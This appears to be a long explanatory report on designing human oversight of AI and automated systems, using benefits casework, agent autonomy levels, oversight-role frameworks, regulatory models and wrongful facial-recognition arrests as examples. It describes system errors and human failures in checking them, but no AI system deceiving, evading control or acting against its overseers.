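The fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019 shows how a person's response can depend on the information a system provides, although the cathedral's alarm was a simple system without AI. The alarm sent the word "fire", without a precise location, to an employee on his third day in the job. He sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then called his manager, who did not pick up. More than thirty minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade. Even if the employee or the guard was partly to blame, a message that named the right attic would have helped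 them both.

When a person and a system interact over many exchanges, fatigue and small biases can build up, and it may be unclear who is responsible for which step. A long exchange can also make the person seem to have influenced the result when their answers barely changed it.

A fatal accident in March 2018 involved several kinds of failure. An Uber test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Its developers had not programmed it to recognise someone crossing outside a crosswalk, so it kept classifying her as something else. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber expected the driver to keep her hands just above the wheel without touching it, and she had not needed to do anything else for 19 minutes. She was looking down, allegedly at her phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision.

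Chiodo and colleagues class the driver's role as trivial monitoring, which seems doubtful by their own definition. They count uninvited interventions as queries, and a driver who steers redirects the car rather than only halting it. Baum and Laux's term "corrective" describes her role better, at least while she still had time to react. With 0.2 seconds' warning, she could do very little by steering, and Chiodo and colleagues list the late warning and the short time to react among the failures.

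### Explaining a decision and attributing responsibility

According to Chiodo and colleagues, involved interaction makes a decision more transparent, because the program has to put its intermediate steps into terms that a person can answer, but it also unavoidably makes it harder to say who caused the result. With endpoint action, an investigator can compare what the program handed over with what the person chose. In a long exchange, the two contributions are harder to separate, because the person's answers change the program's next questions and those questions change how the person sees the case.

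Suppose a caseworker answering questions in benefits software wrongly enters that a claimant's lodger is his partner. The software then displays a question about the lodger's income but none about whether the two share expenses, and it stops the payment. An investigator can follow every step in the log and still not know how to divide responsibility between the caseworker and whoever designed the questions.

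The argument that this is unavoidable is weaker than the example. More real queries create more possible paths, which makes the outcome harder to predict. But Chiodo and colleagues treat predicting an outcome as the same as explaining it afterwards, which it is not. A record of the moves in a chess game shows exactly how it went, even though nobody could have predicted it. An investigator could also change one answer in the log and rerun the program to see whether the result changes, though this would not show whether the caseworker would then have answered later questions differently. Good logs can reduce the difficulty of explaining outcomes, and Chiodo and colleagues have not shown that every gain in one respect must bring a loss in the other.

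### Five roles for the users of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with limited human input. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles an agent's user can have. It treats autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from the agent's ability. Developers can have a very capable agent ask the user before every step, or let a simple one run unattended.

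| User's role | How the work proceeds | What the user controls | What the user lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | She plans, and the agent helps when she calls on it | Every action, by requesting or approving it | An agent that plans the work for her |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work, often in parallel | The plan and the agent's work, which she can edit or take over at any time | An agent that is always free to help |
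| Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for her knowledge and preferences | Feedback, requests for changes, and pauses | In some designs, any way to edit the work or take over |
| Approver | The agent works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | The conditions for asking her, and each approval or refusal | A say in the other steps |
| Observer | The agent does everything | An emergency off switch | Any way to change the agent's course |

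To show that the roles do not depend on the agent's ability, Feng and colleagues give the same agent the same request five times, with the user in a different role each time. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. For example, an operator searches for reports herself and has the agent summarise them. A consultant tells the agent which literature to explore further. An approver supplies a password and confirms a report format the agent has chosen. An observer can follow the activity log and receives a finished report.

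The name "approver" can mislead, because in this scheme an approver is asked only about consequential actions. Someone who must approve every action is called an operator. How well the approver role works depends largely on whether the agent identifies which actions are consequential.

The names also conflict with those in an older scale by Morris and colleagues, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) shows by presenting both. In the older scale, the names describe the AI, so a "consultant" is an AI that helps only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is a person who advises an agent running the work. A contract that allows an agent to operate "at consultant level" should therefore specify whether the consultant is the person or the AI.

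Feng and colleagues only sketch how to test an agent's level of autonomy. A tester would first run the agent without help, then let a standby user do more and more until the agent reached a set success rate. But a weak agent needs more help than a strong one, so the test would partly measure ability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles to classify agents that companies build for themselves, with stricter controls at higher levels of autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the levels for regulated settings and separates the question of who must approve an action from whether anyone can undo it. For example, one caseworker might approve draft letters and another might approve payments to a foreign account, but only the first can easily undo a mistake.

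### Placing the benefits caseworker

Suppose a caseworker must sign each of the 500 payment stops that the office's algorithm recommends, and she can only sign or refuse. Baum and Laux would call her a necessary link, while Chiodo and colleagues would describe her work as trivial monitoring. These descriptions can both be right, because no payment stops without her signature but she has no influence on what the algorithm recommends.

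The label "trivial" is still debatable here. If she refuses a stop, the payment continues, which is the right result for someone the algorithm flagged by mistake. If a continued payment counts as an output, she is choosing between two outputs, and the set-up becomes endpoint action. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as an output before the set-up can be classified mathematically. Either way, her powers are limited. If a claimant's entitlement has fallen by $40 a month, the payment should be reduced by that amount, but she can only stop it or leave it at the full amount.

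The caseworker fits neither of Baum and Laux's definitions when all 10,000 claims are considered together. She is not necessary for the 9,500 that go through without her, but the 500 stops do not take effect by default. Baum and Laux could reasonably reply that these are separate processes, but an office that describes its system as a whole may not notice the distinction.

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In the benefits office that is the manager who starts the monthly run, so the caseworker strictly has no role. If the scheme is extended to her, she is an approver, because the algorithm handles most claims alone and requires her approval only for the serious step. If we consider only the 500 stops, she approves every action, as an operator does, but she does no planning.

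Other arrangements in the same office would move her, or bring in someone else:

| Arrangement | Necessary or corrective | Type of computation | Nearest user role |
|---|---|---|---|
| She signs or refuses each stop | Necessary | Trivial monitoring | Approver |
| Each stop takes effect on Friday unless she objects | Corrective | Trivial monitoring | None; she can block single stops, but the algorithm does not wait for her |
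| She reads the evidence and chooses to stop, reduce or continue the payment | Necessary | Endpoint action | Operator, though the algorithm picks the files |
| She and the program exchange questions until they reach a result | Necessary | Involved interaction | Collaborator if she can take over, otherwise consultant |
| A manager watches the run and can only shut it down | Corrective | Trivial monitoring | Observer |

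Signing and objecting fall under the same type of computation, but their effects differ greatly when the office runs out of time. If it reviews 300 files at random and leaves 200 unread, about 160 of the unread recommendations to stop payments will be right and 40 wrong. If a stop needs a signature, all 200 payments continue, and the office overpays about 160 people until someone reads their files. If a stop takes effect unless someone objects, the office saves that money, but about 40 people lose payments they are entitled to.

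## Writing a role that can be carried out

A benefits office can require a caseworker's decision before any payment stops and still give her a job that nobody could do. She may have no working way to restore a payment, or never see the letter that would show her the mistake. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take reducing risk as the main aim of oversight, and call an overseer effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

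### Four conditions, and roles that fail on one of them

Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much she needs depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a program that rates university applicants may only need the power to disregard a rating and report problems to the provider.

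Suppose a caseworker has all the records, stays alert and wants to restore wrongly stopped payments, but her objections go to a mailbox that the payments team opens a month later. Her role fails only because she lacks causal power. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option because it only seems to let her influence the result. A real but unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, still counts as causal power.

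Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. The person needs to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. A caseworker who can restore any payment with one click, but who sees only a name, a score and the word "stop", fails on this condition alone. Explaining the score to her might not be enough, because she may also need to understand the data behind it, such as whether an income was monthly or a one-off.

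Self-control means that the person can choose any course of action open to her and follow it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. This can happen even if the controls work, the screens show everything, and she sincerely wants to prevent accidents. Telling her to concentrate will not help much, because the fault lies in the job. Someone who stops paying attention will usually soon lack knowledge as well, but self-control is still a separate condition, because a fully alert person can lack the information she needs or a way to intervene.

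Fitting intentions means that the person wants to do what the role is for. For example, a racist who oversees university admissions may override the program whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Sterz and colleagues consider him morally responsible for what he does, because he has the power, the knowledge and the self-control, but they consider his oversight ineffective. Employers can also create unfitting intentions by accident, such as by requiring a personnel manager both to prevent unfair rejections and to invite only the best candidates. If she can correct an unfair score only by inviting someone who looks weaker, the second duty gives her a reason to neglect the first.

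Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, and training is the only one they expect to help with all four conditions. Some factors can work in either direction. A caseworker may be more careful if she has to justify her decisions, but she may let an error stand if she has to file a report only when she overrides the algorithm. In a badly designed job, people may instead override outputs to feel needed.

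The conditions come from philosophical and psychological argument rather than from a trial. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is sufficient, because it varies between settings. This makes the definition almost circular, because knowledge counts as sufficient if it enables the person to reduce the risk. An office may therefore discover that she knew too little only after she has missed something. The conditions are more useful for explaining why a role fails than for predicting that one will work.

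### The task layer and the oversight layer

In the summer of 2025, researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to discuss human oversight. Their report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), lists clear roles and duties among the conditions that support oversight, along with enough time and resources. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for describing such roles that also came out of the meeting.

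The framework has two layers. The task layer contains the work, the AI system, any people who do the work with it, and the rules and procedures around them. The oversight layer contains the job of reducing the risks of that work, the overseers, any technology that supports them, and their rules and procedures. In a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in brain scans, the radiologist who makes the diagnosis is in the task layer, and a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses is in the oversight layer. One person can work in both, as a radiologist does when she corrects a wrong result and then reports that the program keeps making the same mistake.

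Gaube and colleagues turn the framework into a template that an organisation can fill in. For the task layer, it records the goals and risks of the work, the system's known weaknesses, and the abilities and authority of the people who use it. For the oversight layer, it records:

- **Task:** the purpose of the oversight, its goals, and the ways in which the oversight itself could fail.
- **Competence:** the knowledge and skills the overseers need.
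- **Authority:** what they may decide, such as whether they can halt the system.
- **Responsibilities:** what they must monitor, the thresholds at which they must act, and when they must pass a problem on.
- **Reporting lines:** who receives incident reports, and how the overseers coordinate with technical, legal and operational staff.

The organisation then describes the process, including which signals the overseers watch and how often, how they assess a risk, how they decide, and what action they can take. It repeats these entries for each level of oversight it needs, such as individual cases, the system as a whole and legal compliance.

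Gaube and colleagues also distinguish whether an overseer is able to intervene from whether the intervention is feasible. A caseworker may have the authority and skill to restore a payment, but if each restoration takes four hours of paperwork, she cannot do it for 60 claimants a month. A role description that lists her powers but not the time needed to use them would not show this problem.

### Four trials of the template

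Small teams of the framework's co-authors, each with expertise in the relevant field, filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These were exercises on paper with example systems.

In the hiring example, a program rates recorded video interviews from 0 to 100. It transcribes each applicant's answers and evaluates them with a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially if the applicant's first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score. A hiring manager decides whom to invite and judges whether each score is usable, using a tool that warns her about poor audio. A technician compares scores across groups of applicants, and compliance officers assess whether reported problems amount to unfairness.

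Filling in the template revealed a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave oversight to the other. Gaube and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility and conclude that the roles need clearer definitions. They do not say which two overseers they mean, but the technician and the compliance officer would fit, since both can stop the program. If scores fall for applicants with a foreign accent, the technician might report it and wait for a ruling on fairness, while the compliance officer waits to hear whether the program has a fault.

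The completed template does not solve this problem. It leaves the decision to intervene to each overseer's training and discretion, and sets no threshold at which anyone has to act. A rule could solve it. For example, the rule could require the technician to stop the program once more than 15% of the words in any group's transcripts are wrong, and let the compliance officer decide when to restart it. The hiring manager has a conflict of her own, because she is also responsible for filling the post quickly.

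In air traffic control, AI predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warns of collisions and recommends new flight paths. A controller can accept, change or reject a recommendation, check it with a pilot or a supervisor, or temporarily switch off a function. Supervisors look across several sectors of airspace and can merge or split them to even out the work. The team again recorded unclear responsibilities as a risk, this time between the controller and the supervisor, and also listed the controllers' workload as a risk.

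In the insulin example, the overseer is, unusually, the patient. People with type 1 diabetes wear a sensor that measures their glucose and a pump that adjusts their insulin, often while they sleep. The patient, or sometimes a parent or school nurse, can override a dose or turn the automation off. Clinicians review the records every three months or so. According to the completed template, the patient monitors the system continuously. She cannot do this while asleep, so at night her oversight depends on an alarm waking her. The team noted that a faulty sensor or a flat battery can cause the alarm to fail. The role therefore fails on self-control and epistemic access at night, although the patient has full authority and a strong reason to use it.

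In the diagnostic example, a program looks for bleeding in brain scans. The radiologist can override it in any individual case, while senior radiologists and safety staff look for patterns across cases and can suspend it. The team recorded two risks that a better role description could reduce. The radiologist may not know when she should intervene, and responsibility may again become diffuse among those who watch the system as a whole.

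Three of the four trials found some version of the same problem, in which several people share a duty and none of them knows who has to act. This is a useful result for an exercise on paper. But the people who filled in the template had also helped create it, and nobody measured whether overseers catch more errors with a completed template than without one.

### Role ambiguity and role conflict

In their 1964 book *Organizational Stress*, organisational psychologist Robert Kahn and his colleagues treated a role as what other people expect of whoever holds a position. Role ambiguity means that the person lacks the information she needs to meet those expectations. Role conflict means that meeting one expectation makes it harder to meet another. A single manager can create a conflict by demanding careful reviews of more files than the time allows. Conflict can also come from two managers who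 want different things, two roles held by one person, or a job that goes against the person's values.

The two problems need different remedies. A clearer role description can help a caseworker who doesn't know whether she may restore a payment. But if she knows she must carefully review 500 files in the time needed for 300, she needs fewer files, because a clearer description won't make the work possible.

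John Rizzo, Robert House and Sidney Lirtzman turned both ideas into a questionnaire in 1970, in *Role Conflict and Ambiguity in Complex Organizations*. Employees rate, for example, how well they know their responsibilities or how often they receive incompatible requests. Many later studies used the questionnaire. One weakness is that the two scores may partly reflect how people respond to pleasant and unpleasant wording, because the ambiguity statements all describe a clear role and the conflict statements all describe a difficult one.

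In a 2000 meta-analysis, which combined the results of many studies, Travis Tubre and Judith Collins found that job performance had a correlation of −0.21 with role ambiguity and −0.07 with role conflict. A correlation of −1 would mean that performance falls in an exact straight line as ambiguity or conflict rises, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

A correlation of −0.21 is modest. If clarity and performance both follow a bell curve, about 57% of employees with above-median clarity would perform above the median, compared with 43% of those with below-median clarity. Clarity may not cause all of this difference, because good employees may be better at finding out what their managers want.

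The correlation between role conflict and job performance is close to zero, but conflict can still do harm in oversight. If a personnel manager neglects fairness to fill posts quickly, her boss may rate her performance highly. The rating would then not reflect the harm to the applicants she should have protected.

Nobody appears to have tested whether a clearer role makes people better at overseeing AI. The meta-analysis covers jobs in general, and catching an algorithm's occasional errors may be different. Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by giving two groups of caseworkers the same files, powers and time, planting some errors, and varying only the role description. They might find that the wording matters little and that most of the benefit comes from the powers and time an office must provide before it can honestly write a clear description.

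### Overseers who went back to grading

The closest study is *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), which describes four workshops. The twelve participants, three in each workshop, were students and researchers in computer science or psychology who had graded before. They had 20 minutes to check the grades a language model had given to two exercises with 41 answers each. They learned that university rules required a person to oversee the system. Afterwards they discussed the experience, and in a second session they designed a better interface on paper.

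In all four workshops, participants began by grading the answers themselves and comparing their grades with the program's. They found this inefficient and frustrating. With 82 answers and 20 minutes, they had less than 15 seconds for each. One participant knew that she was supposed to oversee the program but "reverted to old habits of grading exams" because the answers were laid out like an exam. Some participants felt useless, bored or tired.

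They then came up with other approaches. Some would look only at answers with no points or full points, where they expected the program to do worse. Others would look for students who had failed because of a mistake by the program. One participant who did this had a better experience than the rest of her group because she felt she was protecting someone. Another, who had looked for students with too many points, felt bad about taking points away.

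Faas and colleagues identified four needs from the discussions: participants wanted to understand their own role, understand the program, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with other people or even with the program as a kind of colleague. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each grade so that nobody would feel obliged to go through every grade. One separated finding errors from fixing them. Another added a "Board of Shame" where overseers could share odd answers, and one group wanted a penguin that danced when a student did well.

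The researchers combined these results with the SMART model of work design, which holds that good work is stimulating, allows mastery and autonomy, connects people with others, and makes tolerable demands. They arrived at twelve points for designers to consider:

- **Stimulation:** variety in the skills used, and a meaningful contribution.
- **Mastery:** understanding the AI, understanding the role, and feedback on progress and results.
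- **Autonomy:** some choice over when and how to do the work.
- **Relationships:** contact with other overseers, with the people affected, and with the AI.
- **Tolerable demands:** protection from overload and from conflicting duties.

Faas and colleagues acknowledge that these points can work against each other. Showing an overseer how many answers she has not checked gives her feedback, but it may also lead her to go back to grading everything. Preventing her from correcting grades directly makes it clearer that grading is not her job, but it also reduces her causal power. This may be acceptable in the grading task, where nothing is urgent and she can ask the program to evaluate an answer again, but it would not be acceptable in the benefits office, where a claimant may be waiting for the money.

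The workshops are a good source of ideas but weak evidence of what works. Twelve people did an unfamiliar task for 20 minutes, and the researchers did not measure how many errors the participants caught or compare the new interfaces with the original. The researchers also interpreted the discussions with work design theory in mind, so the findings' close fit with the SMART model does not independently support it. Participants were told to check whether the grades were correct, which gave them a good reason to grade the answers themselves, much as a caseworker told to "check the algorithm" might start deciding claims from scratch.

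### A role description for the benefits office

Suppose the office has three reviewers, who share the 300 careful reviews it can manage each month. It might give each of them this description:

> You find payments that the algorithm would wrongly stop, and you keep them going. The systems manager, not you, is responsible for judging the algorithm as a whole. You review up to 100 files a month, each containing the claim, the claimant's letters, the records the algorithm used and its reason for recommending a stop. You may telephone the claimant. You can continue, reduce or stop a payment without asking anyone, and no payment in your files changes until you decide. You give a short reason for every decision, whether or not you agree with the algorithm. If a case depends on a rule you cannot interpret, you send it to the legal officer. If you find the same mistake in five files in one month,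 you tell the systems manager that day, and she decides whether to hold the remaining stops. You need experience of deciding claims without the algorithm, and you will continue to decide five a month that way to stay in practice. You answer for the decisions in your files, as long as you had the records and time described here. The office manager answers for files that nobody reviews. A colleague checks a sample of your decisions every month. We do not judge you by how quickly you work or how often you agree with the algorithm.

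The description covers all four conditions. The reviewer can change the payment, and she has the records and may ask the claimant about them. The limit of 100 files helps her stay attentive, and she gains nothing by agreeing with the algorithm just to save time. The description also names one person who must act on a repeated mistake, which the hiring example did not. The threshold of five is a guess, and the office should change it if the systems manager receives too many trivial reports or hears about serious faults too late.

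A vaguer version might read:

> The reviewer provides human oversight of the algorithm, exercises professional judgement, helps to ensure fair and accurate decisions, and escalates concerns where appropriate.

Nothing in this is wrong, and it would probably look fine in a policy document. The difference appears when the reviewer has to act.

| Situation | Under the model description | Under the vague version |
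|---|---|---|
| The algorithm has counted a one-off payment as monthly income | She continues the payment | She can note the error, but has to find out who may restore the payment |
| The claimant's entitlement has fallen by $40 a month | She reduces the payment by $40 | She does not know whether reducing it is an option |
| Five files contain the same mistake | She tells the systems manager that day | She has to decide whether this is a "concern", and whose |
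| The month ends and she has not finished her files | The payments continue until she decides | She may approve the rest unread to avoid a backlog |
| A claimant complains about a stop that nobody reviewed | The office manager answers for it | The claimant may blame her, because she "provides human oversight" |

An experienced and confident reviewer might do equally well with the vague version. She would phone the claimant, persuade the payments team to restore the money, and go to the systems manager without waiting for a fifth file. She might even do better with it in a situation that the model description doesn't cover. A new colleague with the same vague version would have to work out for herself what powers she had, and might conclude that she had none.

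A precise description can also be false. The office might write that reviewers can reduce a payment even though its software only lets them stop or continue it. Before relying on the description, the office could ask a new reviewer to carry out every step on twenty old files with known errors. If she cannot reduce a payment by $40, the office has to change the software or remove that power from the description.

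## How the setting changes the design

The reviewer in the benefits office has time to telephone a claimant, but an officer in charge of an air defence system has no time for such checks before a missile lands, so she needs a different role. Crootof and colleagues advise lawmakers to consider such circumstances, but mostly don't say which design choice each circumstance should change.

### Nine features of a setting

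The time available determines whether a person can act on a case. If she has only seconds, she has to do most of her work beforehand, by setting limits on what the system may do. The system needs a safe way to fail without her, such as stopping or returning to base. Crootof and colleagues note that pilots of some aircraft cannot override certain automatic protections when the reaction has to be very fast.

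Whether a decision can be reversed affects whether a person should review it before or after it takes effect. A bank can unblock a card within minutes, so its fraud filter can block the card first and a clerk can correct any mistake later. Nobody can undo a night in a cell, so a person has to check an arrest before it is made.

The kind of harm affects which purpose takes priority. An algorithm that predicts which sewers need maintenance is unlikely to insult anyone, so the person checking it only has to improve the predictions. If a decision could take away someone's freedom, that person also needs a hearing and reasons for the decision.

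Volume limits the share of cases a person can examine. A judge can consider every sentence she passes, but an office with 500 recommended stops and time for 300 reviews needs a rule for choosing which to review and a default for the rest.

When errors are likely to stay hidden, someone has to check a sample of the results that nobody questioned. A customer whose card the bank has wrongly blocked will soon complain, but a claimant who is overpaid has little reason to. Gaube and colleagues assign this kind of checking to a separate layer of oversight, where a designer might notice that a program is gradually becoming less accurate and retrain it.

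Human review is mainly worth paying for if the reviewer has, or can get, information that the algorithm lacks. If she sees only the algorithm's inputs, the organisation might do better to spend the money on improving the algorithm.

A reviewer's expertise and standing affect how much discretion and protection she should have. A senior radiologist can overrule a program and expect colleagues to listen. A contractor's new employee may recognise a wrong result but let it pass because she is afraid of losing her job.

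Incentives can undermine a role that seems well designed. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids. Appriss, the company behind it, insists that the score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high-risk score may face prosecution for overprescribing, so she has a reason to follow the score even when it has wrongly flagged someone with cancer. The state would have to protect doctors who record a good reason for disregarding the score, because a better screen would not help them much.

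Finally, existing law can rule out some designs. According to Crootof and colleagues, France bans automated decisions in its courts, so a judge has to decide, however accurate an algorithm becomes. European and British data protection rules also limit some automated decisions.

### Missiles, sentences, scans and claims

The times and defaults in this comparison are rough judgements based on the features above. The brain scan entry builds on Gaube and colleagues' hospital example.

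| Setting | Purpose of human involvement | Time for it | Sensible default if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Set limits beforehand and stop a malfunction | Seconds to a few minutes | Fire at objects that meet the limits, and at nothing else |
| Criminal sentencing | Hear the defendant, give reasons and answer for the sentence | Days to weeks | No sentence; a risk score has no effect by itself |
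| Emergency brain scans | Find bleeding that the program missed and dismiss false alarms | Minutes | A flagged scan moves up the queue, but no treatment starts; a doctor still reads the other scans |
| Benefit claims | Correct wrong stops and hear the claimant | Days | The payment continues |

Each of these defaults can cause harm. A defendant may wait in jail to be sentenced. Moving one scan up the queue delays others, perhaps including one with bleeding that the program missed.

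The right default can also differ within a setting. In 1983, a Soviet early warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, decided it was probably a false alarm and, against his orders, did not respond with force. Twenty minutes later, he learned that he was right. It can make sense to fire an interceptor automatically at an incoming missile, but an automatic counterattack could start a war over a faulty sensor. The two decisions are about equally urgent, but a mistake in the second does far more harm.

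### Three American models of regulation

Crootof and colleagues compare three fields in which American regulators already deal with people and machines together. They describe the rules as of 2022.

The federal railway regulator sets detailed design rules for systems that stop trains automatically. Designers must keep the operator in the loop for at least 30 minutes at a time and prevent her from relying too much on the machine. The system must warn her adequately before she has to act and show her what it is doing and why. Urgent information belongs in the centre of her field of view and less urgent information at the lower right, and designers may use no more than seven colours. Companies must also record their assumptions about how people will perform so that they can later compare those assumptions with experience.

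Rules this specific suit a field where the equipment and the work are much the same everywhere and change slowly. They would soon be out of date in an office that replaces its software every year.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies on licensing. Since the Three Mile Island accident, certain applicants to build a reactor have had to submit a control room design that reflects the latest knowledge of human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. The regulation leaves the details to other documents, including 563 pages of guidelines on topics such as displays, alarms and workstations. Licensing suits a small number of large, expensive installations because the regulator can examine each design before construction.

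The Food and Drug Administration requires the makers of certain medical devices, such as machines that compress a patient's chest during resuscitation, to test whether the intended users can operate them effectively. Its guidance on design is much more general. The agency advises designers to make an interface logical and intuitive, without specifying the number of colours, and focuses more on where people will use the device. The room may be dark or noisy, or contain several similar models, and a moving vehicle may shake. General guidance combined with required testing suits products that many different people use in many places.

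A benefits office is more like the medical device example than the railway one, because staff, software and claims vary between offices. It could test its system with real caseworkers before using it. It could also record its assumptions, as the railways do. If it assumes that reviewers find nine out of ten errors in the files they open, it can plant errors in some of those files and check whether reviewers find that many.

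But all three models come from safety-critical fields, where regulators can count deaths and injuries, and nearly everyone agrees there should be fewer. In the benefits office, people may disagree about what a fair result is, and a regulator would have to settle that before it could measure success.

### Police facial recognition

A facial recognition program compares a face, such as one from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns the most similar ones. Crootof and colleagues use facial recognition to show how a lawmaker could start with a purpose, consider the context, and then choose a design, though they do not argue that adding a person is the right way to regulate the technology.

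If a lawmaker wants to prevent false arrests, the human reviewer's main purpose is to correct the system's errors, including its higher error rates for women and people of colour. A lawmaker who wanted to slow down police surveillance would need a different design, as would one who only wanted to protect the police from legal challenges.

In American policing, the context includes the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, and a long history of police surveillance of Black communities. To arrest someone, the police need probable cause, which means facts that give them good reason to believe the person committed a crime. A person who checks matches might prevent some false arrests, but would not reduce the power that the technology gives the police.

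Crootof and colleagues suggest that the police buy only programs that meet a minimum standard of accuracy and have passed tests with human checkers. Lawmakers could also require training, decide how much independence and job security the checkers have, and order audits before and during use. Audits are especially important for detecting bias. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory found that the police's national tool was, in some circumstances, more likely to wrongly match Black and Asian people than White people, according to a statement by police and crime commissioners quoted in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026).

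Crootof and colleagues say little about what evidence the checker should use, which is a serious gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a database holds photographs of 10 million people and a face recognition program wrongly matches one innocent person in a million. A search then returns about ten innocent people, plus the culprit if he is in the database. An officer who compares the faces again will find that they look alike, because the program selected them for their resemblance. The officer can probably rule out nearly all the innocent people by checking where each person was at the time of the crime.

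Detroit's former police chief, James Craig, gave a rough estimate that facial recognition would misidentify people 96% of the time if the police used nothing else. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) cites his estimate in its *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed for a man jailed because of a false match. Even when similarity scores are high, many matches can be wrong, because the score measures how alike two pictures are, not the probability that they show the same person. The ACLU and the Innocence Project made this point to a Nevada court, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

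### Arrests that a check should have prevented

In August 2024, a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a picture from the security video through a facial recognition program and settled on Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose police photograph was among the results. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that the department's policy treated a match as a lead that could not establish probable cause without further investigation. Kilmer compared the photograph with the video and wrote that the two men matched. But Osorio lived in Nebraska and was at work there at the time. He spent 15 days in jail in January 2025, and prosecutors dropped the case in May.

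Kilmer had no evidence except the face when he checked the match, and the later checks depended on his account. He wrote in the criminal complaint that he had found the photograph with investigative tools, so a reader would not have known that a program had made the match. The complaint led to a warrant, and a grand jury later indicted Osorio. Adding people to a process does not help much if they all rely on what the first one wrote.

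Robert Dillon's case shows that an officer can look for other evidence and still leave it out of a warrant application. Dillon lived in Fort Myers, Florida, more than 300 miles from the restaurant in Jacksonville Beach where a man had tried to lure a child away. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that police had used a phone to photograph the security footage on a screen, and that the facial recognition program gave a 93% match. The restaurant's manager recognised the man as a regular customer. The investigating officer searched a database of licence plates, which did not place Dillon's cars in the area around that date. According to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the officer mentioned neither this result nor the picture's poor quality when he applied for the arrest warrant. If so, the magistrate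 reviewing the application lacked the facts that would have justified refusing it.

In North Dakota, two police departments received the same facial recognition match and reached different decisions. A woman had used false identity cards to steal from banks in Fargo and West Fargo. The software identified the thief as Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, about 1,200 miles away. According to her lawsuit, West Fargo's police declined to seek charges because they had nothing to support the match (Attack of the Fanboy, *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*). Fargo's police obtained a warrant, and Lipps was in custody from 14 July to 24 December 2025. Her bank records eventually showed that she had been in Tennessee.

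Policies in West Fargo and at state level prohibited officers from relying on a match alone, according to the complaint described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports that, according to their former chief, Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed the search had included surveillance photographs, when it had used a picture from a false identity card. The picture on such a card may not show the person who carries it, so even a perfect match could have led to the wrong woman.

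An officer can also have the right evidence and explain it away. A casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man it had banned, although Killinger was carrying a driving licence in his own name. The officer, Richard Jager, suspected that Killinger had conspired with someone at the licensing authority. He called his sergeant, who told him to make the arrest and check Killinger's fingerprints. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the department had no policy on facial recognition, though Jager later testified that an arrest based on a match required corroboration and that he had none. He might have trusted the licence more if he had known how often the casino's alerts were wrong. The casino's security director estimated around 10%, and a former guard closer to 50%.

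Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which studies policing, counted at least 16 known wrongful arrests from facial recognition in the United States by September 2026. The failure rate of human checks cannot be calculated from this figure, because nobody has a complete count of the arrests or of the false matches that officers caught. West Fargo's refusal is a rare example of a check that apparently worked, and it became known only because the neighbouring department went ahead. Many details of the other cases are allegations that no court has yet tested.

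### What counts as corroboration

In November 2026, the federal judge in Osorio's case ruled that the constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he also refused, at this stage, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal liability unless they violated a clearly established right. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The ruling lets the lawsuit continue and does not bind other courts, but detectives will find it harder to argue that a match alone was enough for an arrest. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants.

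A judge in Cleveland had taken a similar view in January 2025, comparing a match to an anonymous tip. He threw out evidence from a murder suspect's home, including a gun, because police had obtained the search warrant without disclosing that they had used facial recognition. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that prosecutors appealed. The case also shows a drawback of strict rules, since the excluded gun might have helped convict a murderer.

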